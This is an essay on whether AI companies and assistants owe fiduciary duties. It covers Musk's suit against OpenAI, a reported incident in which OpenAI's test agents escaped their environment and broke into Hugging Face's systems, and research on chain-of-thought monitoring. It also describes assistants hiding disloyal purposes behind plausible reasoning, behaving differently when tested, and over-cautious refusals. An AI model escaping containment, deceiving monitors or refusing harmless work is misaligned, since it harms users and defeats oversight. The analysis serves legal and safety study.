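Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had given it money, tried to enforce its purpose himself. In a 2024 lawsuit, he accused Altman and another founder, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the charitable mission and profiting from it, and Microsoft, a major investor, of helping them. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure undone. As in Ana and Ben's case, the money would have gone to the fund, not to the person who sued.

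After a three-week trial in California, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had brought his claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment too late (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). Under the verdict form, that finding ended their deliberations. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it. She found "a substantial amount of evidence" to support it (Michigan Public, 2026).

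OpenAI won, but nobody ruled on whether it had been faithful to its purpose. Musk asked for a separate final judgment on these claims so that he could appeal without waiting for the rest of the case. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language review of the litigation, reports that the court had not granted one and that he had not yet appealed. The case had moved on to Musk's remaining claims, which concerned competition law. The judge doubted that they were viable, given the fierce competition in AI, but asked for fuller arguments before deciding. She also appointed a mediator in July 2026, so the parties could still settle the whole dispute.

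### The Hugging Face attack and the states

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in gave both attorneys general a reason to look at OpenAI again. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that Bonta announced an investigation and served a subpoena in September. Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported on November 2 that Delaware's Department of Justice had also served a subpoena, a year after approving the restructuring.

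California sued the Foundation and the company on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

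The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones. Bonta relied on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a long-established wrong that covers dangers to the community at large. He can use both against any business that deceives or endangers the public, whether or not it has called itself a fiduciary. He did not rely on breach of duty, although the demand for profits sounds like an account of profits and the Foundation's charitable purpose seems to invite such a claim.

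## Whether the objections defeat fiduciary framings of powerful AI

California could sue OpenAI without calling it a fiduciary, so proponents of fiduciary duties for AI have to explain what those duties would add. Proponents also have to address the objections to public fiduciary theory, because a powerful AI system, like a government, may make decisions for millions of people who never agreed to its authority.

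The objections affect the three proposals differently. The critics were writing about governments, so the verdicts in this table are inferences from their arguments.

| Objection | A company owes duties to its users | An assistant is loyal to its user | A company or AI system serves humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The duty is indeterminate | Mostly fails: each user is a definite beneficiary, though users can want opposite things | Mostly fails: one user can say what she wants | Succeeds: people disagree about what would benefit humanity |
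| The duty lacks a remedy | Fails if the law creates the duty: a company has money and can be sued | Succeeds against the system, but not against the people who control it | Partly succeeds: a state can enforce a charity's purpose, but most people cannot sue |
| Judges would displace voters | Mostly fails: courts would restrain a business | Mostly fails: the user is making a private choice | Succeeds against the company's claim to decide for everyone, not against court supervision |
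| The theory misreads private law | Partly succeeds: a caring manner may not amount to a promise of loyalty | Succeeds only if loyalty depends on reasons that nobody can inspect | Succeeds if humanity is the beneficiary, but not if a charity has a stated purpose |

### Booking a flight and running a waiting list

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to book her a flight from London to Lisbon. One flight costs 90 and stops in Madrid for five hours, and a direct flight costs 160. The assistant may not know whether she would pay 70 to save five hours, but it can ask her. Davis's complaint that officials have no single quantity to maximize has little force here, because the user can decide how to trade money against time.

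It is harder to say what loyalty requires when a user asks for something that may be bad for her. Erickson discusses a user who wants advice on the best vape, and suggests that an assistant can provide risky information and warn about the risks without acting as a moral authority. He admits that it is hard to separate the harms an assistant should prevent from the risks a user may choose to run. Ideas of a person's best interest also vary between countries such as India, Germany, Nigeria and the United States. But doctors and lawyers are fiduciaries even though they face the same uncertainty.

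A further problem is that some of an AI company's millions of users want opposite things. A man selling his sofa and a woman who wants to buy it may both use the same company's assistant, which cannot get him the highest price and her the lowest. Galoob and Leib (2018), in *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out*, explain that the American Bar Association's model rules bar a lawyer from acting directly against a current client unless both clients consent. An AI company could ask its users for the same consent and keep each user's information separate.

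Other conflicts affect all users at once. A more cautious model might protect people in a mental-health crisis but refuse harmless questions from everyone else more often. Lange leaves such conflicts for later work, but a duty of impartiality would at least require the company to consider both groups. Trustees of a family trust have similar discretion when they divide money among grandchildren, so this much uncertainty is compatible with a fiduciary duty.

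Suppose an AI system runs a national waiting list for surgery, with 1,000 operations available a week and 50,000 patients waiting. It could start with the patients in the most pain, those who have waited longest or those likely to gain the most years of life. The duty of loyalty would forbid selling places, the duty of care would require accurate medical records, and the duty of impartiality would rule out racial discrimination. A system that met all three duties could still use any of the three orders.

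A more capable system would predict pain and survival better, but people would still disagree about which order of surgery is fair. Benthall and Shekman's procedure for building loyal AI allows for an objective that leaves some outcomes unranked. That would record the disagreement accurately, but the hospital still has to operate on somebody first. If the health minister chooses the order, the system has a clear instruction, but it comes from the minister's decision rather than from the fiduciary duty.

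A duty to humanity leaves even more questions open. A company might have to decide whether to release a system that would speed up medical research but also help criminals break into hospital computers. A person with an incurable disease and a person who runs a hospital are both part of humanity, and they could reasonably disagree about the release. The objection that defeated the broad version of public fiduciary theory therefore defeats this one too. It does not defeat narrower duties, such as a duty not to release the system just to raise the company's share price.

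### Suing the developer

A fiduciary duty could give users a remedy they might not otherwise have. Suppose a company secretly receives 12 from a hotel chain for each room its assistant books, and the assistant books two million rooms. Many guests paid a fair price and liked the hotel, so they would struggle to prove a loss. If the company were their fiduciary, a court could make it hand over all 24 million without proof that anyone had lost money, just as the trustee had to give up his profit on Ana and Ben's field.

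The duty would have to exist first, and Erickson says the law does not currently extend it to conversational AI. Hardly anyone would sue over $12, so enforcement would depend on class actions or a regulator. These are ordinary consumer law problems that legislatures can fix, and they are much less serious than the problem of finding someone to sue a president on behalf of the public.

The assistant itself, however, has no money to hand over, and there is no good reason to assume that the threat of a lawsuit would deter it. Anyone who wants the assistant to be the only fiduciary has no answer to this objection.

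The obvious solution is to sue the people behind the system. Galoob and Leib took this approach to "robo-advisers", programs that give automated financial advice. They thought fiduciary duties should apply to the extent that the humans who design, sell or use the program could betray its customers, for example by programming it to favor the adviser's own products over better ones. Erickson also accepts that the companies, rather than the agent, could be held to the fiduciary standard.

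Several companies may be involved, and Lange would impose each duty on whichever one has the relevant control. A company that sets the goals of training would owe loyalty in how it sets them, while one that monitors the system and decides when to intervene would owe care. *AI Agents and the Law* identifies another possible defendant, the company that puts someone else's model on its own platform. Such companies routinely add instructions to the model, and they could keep these secret from users. If a travel site secretly tells an assistant to hide cheaper hotels, the travel site is the disloyal party, even though another company built the model.

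This solution does not cover assistants that run on open-weight models, which Lange leaves outside his account. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own computer, where its developer can no longer monitor or change it. A user who has modified the model herself may have no one to sue.

Developers can also retrain a system, let outsiders audit it or shut it down, and each of these partly serves the purpose of a private-law remedy. Shutting a system down, like removing a trustee, prevents further breaches but does not compensate the people already harmed. An audit, like the accounts a trustee must keep, can show users what happened and help them prove a claim. Retraining has no close equivalent, because a court can replace a disloyal trustee but cannot change his character.

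None of these returns the hotel commissions, so they cannot replace an account of profits or compensation. But they may be a better way to prevent breaches, and the UK Supreme Court bases the no-profit rule on deterrence. Training an assistant not to favor hotels that pay commissions could do more good than threatening it with a penalty it has no reason to fear. The developer would still want the commissions, so the law would have to deter the developer.

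Training can also cause a breach. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) gives the example of a model that learns to improve a health measure in a way that damages the patient's trust or well-being. The paper regards pursuing such a substitute for the patient's interests as a breach of duty, even if nobody intended it. It also describes an AI counselor that has learned to keep a diagnosis private but reveals it in response to a demand it was not prepared for. The paper recommends that developers repeatedly try to trick such systems before releasing them. This should reduce breaches, but a patient whose diagnosis leaked anyway would still need compensation.

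Prevention matters more for a duty to humanity, because no court could remedy a catastrophe that killed millions of people. Who can enforce the duty also matters. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can hold OpenAI's nonprofit to its charitable purpose, but a farmer in Kenya, equally part of humanity, cannot. A company that had never been a charity could say the same things about serving humanity without owing anyone a duty to do so. The lack of a remedy therefore defeats the general claim that AI companies are humanity's fiduciaries, but not the claim that a charity must keep to its purpose.

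### Who decides for humanity

Critics also object that enforcing fiduciary duties against a government would put judges in place of voters. Jackson argues that a divided public has no agreed interests or instructions, so judges or demagogues would supply their own. For instance, when the House of Lords stopped the Greater London Council's fare cut, it overrode a policy that voters had backed in an election.

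If a court overruled the directors of an AI company about what benefits humanity, it would be taking the decision from the directors and the people who appointed them, not from voters, who never elected the directors. Court supervision would be an improvement, since a judge has to hear both sides, give public reasons and step aside if she owns shares in the company.

Judicial review of the directors' decisions would bring only a limited gain. A judge could check whether the directors had considered the evidence, kept to the company's stated purpose and avoided conflicts of interest. But she would be no better qualified than they are to decide how much risk the world should accept in return for faster medical research. A Delaware judge who tried to decide that question would also be choosing for people in Brazil and India, who have no say in the company or in Delaware's courts.

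A private company can displace democratic choice before anyone goes to court. If it decides what is good for humanity and acts on it, it settles questions that legislatures or treaties might otherwise have settled. It could also cite its fiduciary duty as a reason for governments not to regulate it, much as Khan and Pozen feared social networks would. Jackson prefers corporate law as a model for public office because it gives shareholders votes as well as lawsuits, but humanity has no vote at any AI company. Her argument about public officials applies at least as strongly to a company that claims to know humanity's interests, though court supervision would slightly reduce the problem.

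Duties to users raise much less difficulty. A court that stops a company from taking secret commissions does not overrule voters, and if a legislature has enacted the duty, the court is carrying out the legislature's decision. It is less clear what courts should do when people ask an AI assistant about politics. The company could influence an election by shaping the answers around its view of what users should know, and a judge who corrected it would have to say what a loyal answer was.

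### A hedge fund run by software

The remaining objection is that fiduciary framings misread private law. For companies, the main doubt is whether an assistant's attentive manner amounts to an undertaking to put the user first. A statute could remove this doubt by imposing the duty directly. For humanity, the difficulty is that, as Endicott argues, people in general are not in Ana and Ben's position. OpenAI's nonprofit avoids this difficulty because the law already recognizes charities that serve a purpose.

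The idea of a loyal AI assistant raises the more basic question of whether software can be loyal at all. Galoob and Leib came close to this question with an imaginary hedge fund. Its managers charge the usual fee of 2 percent of the money they manage and 20 percent of the profits. They have no conflict of interest, and their investors do well, but the fund's software has been choosing investments at random. Galoob and Leib think the managers were disloyal and might have to hand back their fee.

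Criddle and Fox-Decent replied in *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory* that they knew of no real case like this, although algorithmic trading is well established. They thought the example showed only that Galoob and Leib's idea of loyalty differs from the law's.

Criddle and Fox-Decent's reply describes a fund that relies on software but leaves out the important detail that the software chose at random. Galoob and Leib later pointed to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, which says that an agent breaches his duty to act in good faith if he flips a coin instead of finding out what he needs to know. This is so even if he would have been entitled to make the same choice after an honest attempt to inform himself. Managers who knowingly let random software invest their clients' money look much like this agent. Criddle and Fox-Decent are right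 that using software is not disloyal in itself, and the comparison does not extend to managers who carefully tested a good trading program.

In both versions, the managers are the fiduciaries, and the software is something they chose well or badly. The example therefore supports a duty on companies that deploy AI more than a duty on AI systems. In 2018, Galoob and Leib wrote that their theory gave no clear support for imposing fiduciary duties in the case of "black-box" advisers, whose workings even their programmers cannot explain. Such systems, they wrote, do not seem to create a risk of betrayal as human advisers do. They allowed that other arguments might support the duties.

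Modern AI assistants are black boxes in this sense, but people still choose what to reward in training and what secret instructions to add. A developer can betray its users through these choices even if it can't explain how the model reaches a particular answer. Galoob and Leib's doubt is therefore a good reason not to accuse the model of treachery, though it gives us little reason to excuse the developer.

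If loyalty is a matter of conduct, an AI system can comply with it. Testers can check whether an assistant took a commission, revealed a secret or exceeded its instructions, as Liu did with negotiating agents. They can also test part of robustness by checking whether the assistant responds when the user's needs change. Galoob and Leib compare a fiduciary who doesn't respond to such changes to a stopped clock, which is right only by coincidence. A tester can run software through the same decision a hundred times with different facts, which is impossible with a human trustee. If the traveler is now in a wheelchair and the assistant still recommends the flight with a difficult connection, it has failed the test. These results are useful only if the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

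### Reading the system's reasons

Conduct can look loyal even when its purpose is disloyal. In *Item Software v Fassihi*, an English case that Galoob and Leib discuss, a director urged his company to bargain hard with its main supplier. His advice seemed defensible, but he was secretly urging the supplier to end the relationship so that he could take over the business himself. The court held him liable for failing to disclose his plan. An AI assistant could also give defensible advice for a hidden purpose, and a user who saw only the advice would not know.

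Many AI models write out intermediate steps before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. This text resembles the notebook in which Leib and Galoob's surgeon wrote her plan to cut the wrong tendon. If loyalty depends on why an agent acts, the chain of thought is an obvious place to look for evidence of loyalty.

Users often cannot read a model's raw reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic can return it to the customer, while OpenAI deliberately provides only summaries from its reasoning models as a safety measure. A traveler who suspected an OpenAI assistant of favoring a hotel chain would therefore depend on evidence controlled by the company whose loyalty she doubted. Giving a court or an independent auditor access could solve this problem without making the reasoning public.

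It is harder to establish that a model's written reasoning is its real reasoning, because a chain of thought comes with no proof that it is genuine. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that people who rely on chains of thought tend to confuse several things. A chain of thought may not reflect what happened inside the model. Even if it does, a monitor may not be able to use it to detect bad behavior.

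They illustrate this with two studies of three open-weight models. In a task about security vulnerabilities, the researchers found evidence that the models contained relevant information that influenced their output, but a monitor that had the reference answer did no better than always guessing the most common category. In a factual task, the models received a hint attributed to an authority. The monitor could tell which answers had changed, but seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism that caused the change.

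The factual task is encouraging for anyone who thinks loyalty concerns conduct, because a monitor can catch a changed answer without knowing what caused it. Leib and Galoob would also want to know why the model changed its answer, so the task is less encouraging for their view. Neither study tested loyalty, so applying the results to fiduciary duties is an inference. Li and colleagues recommend that developers report separate evidence for each property they claim.

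*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats successful monitoring as a chain of five conditions, each with an indicator of whether it still holds. One condition is that the model must need written reasoning for complex tasks. If it could do the difficult work internally, it might produce a reassuring explanation that had little to do with its decision. An auditor could use the proposed disclosures to see that monitoring had become less reliable, even if nobody knew exactly why.

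OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Fortune (2026) reported that several AI safety experts were more worried about the precedent its design set. They feared that other companies would take the same approach further and eventually build models whose reasoning people could not read at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning open to monitoring.

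If that happened, nobody could verify a duty that depended on a model's private reasons. Criddle and Fox-Decent's test, which concerns the reasons an official gives rather than his motives, would be easier to apply. An AI system that ran the surgery waiting list could generate an explanation of why one patient came before another, and a reviewer could check it against the medical records and the rules. She could reject a bad explanation without knowing how the system had produced it.

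This works best for decisions that are easy to check. It works much less well when a highly capable system advises a company that its successor is safe to release, because the reviewers may not understand the evidence well enough to find a flaw. A hidden purpose would matter most in that case and be hardest to detect. The part of the objection about reasoning is weak when applied to travel assistants, but it becomes stronger as people rely on systems for judgments they cannot make themselves.

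### A standard for designers

The best defense of the fiduciary framings is that a duty can guide design even if no court enforces it. Engineers have to choose a system's goals before it has harmed anyone. An instruction to serve the user's interests and not the company's is open-ended but a better starting point than an instruction to keep her talking. Erickson calls this approach fiduciary design. On his account, an assistant whose company takes money from payday lenders would say so when a user asked about small-business loans. It could also ask about her privacy preferences at the start of a conversation so she would not have to search through menus. A developer could also adopt Lange's procedures without waiting for a lawsuit.

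Private law gives this reply some support. Galoob and Leib note that courts enforce fiduciary loyalty fairly rarely, and one explanation they give is that the law has to guide two kinds of people. A vague standard encourages conscientious people to keep thinking about what they owe, while clear prohibitions restrain people who would cheat if they could get away with it. Policing everyone's motives could be self-defeating, because someone who acts only from fear of punishment is not loyal. An AI system might be well suited to the vague standard, since it could learn from court decisions, as Nay proposed, and its training would not have to rely on threats.

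But Galoob and Leib's explanation also depends on the clear prohibitions. The company that trains the assistant can profit from slight disloyalty, and a voluntary standard does not restrain a company willing to cheat.

Under this reply, the beneficiary also loses her claim. A woman whose assistant steered her toward an expensive mortgage could complain that the assistant was badly designed, but she could not recover the commission. The company would judge what loyalty required, although the no-conflict rule exists because people are poor judges of their own temptations. It could also lower the standard when loyalty became expensive. No user could have sued to restore the Charter's fiduciary duty when OpenAI left it out of its newer principles.

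A design standard needs neither remedies nor judges, so it avoids the objections about them, but it is still open to the objection about indeterminacy. Engineers trying to build a system loyal to humanity face the same disagreement about the waiting list as a judge would, and they have to settle it in the design. The reply therefore works well for an assistant with one user but poorly for the most ambitious proposal.

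Consumer law could restore some enforcement. If a company advertised its assistant as loyal but secretly took commissions, a state could sue it for deceiving customers under the kind of unfair competition law that California has used against OpenAI. The company would be liable for its false promise rather than its disloyalty, so it could avoid future liability by promising less.
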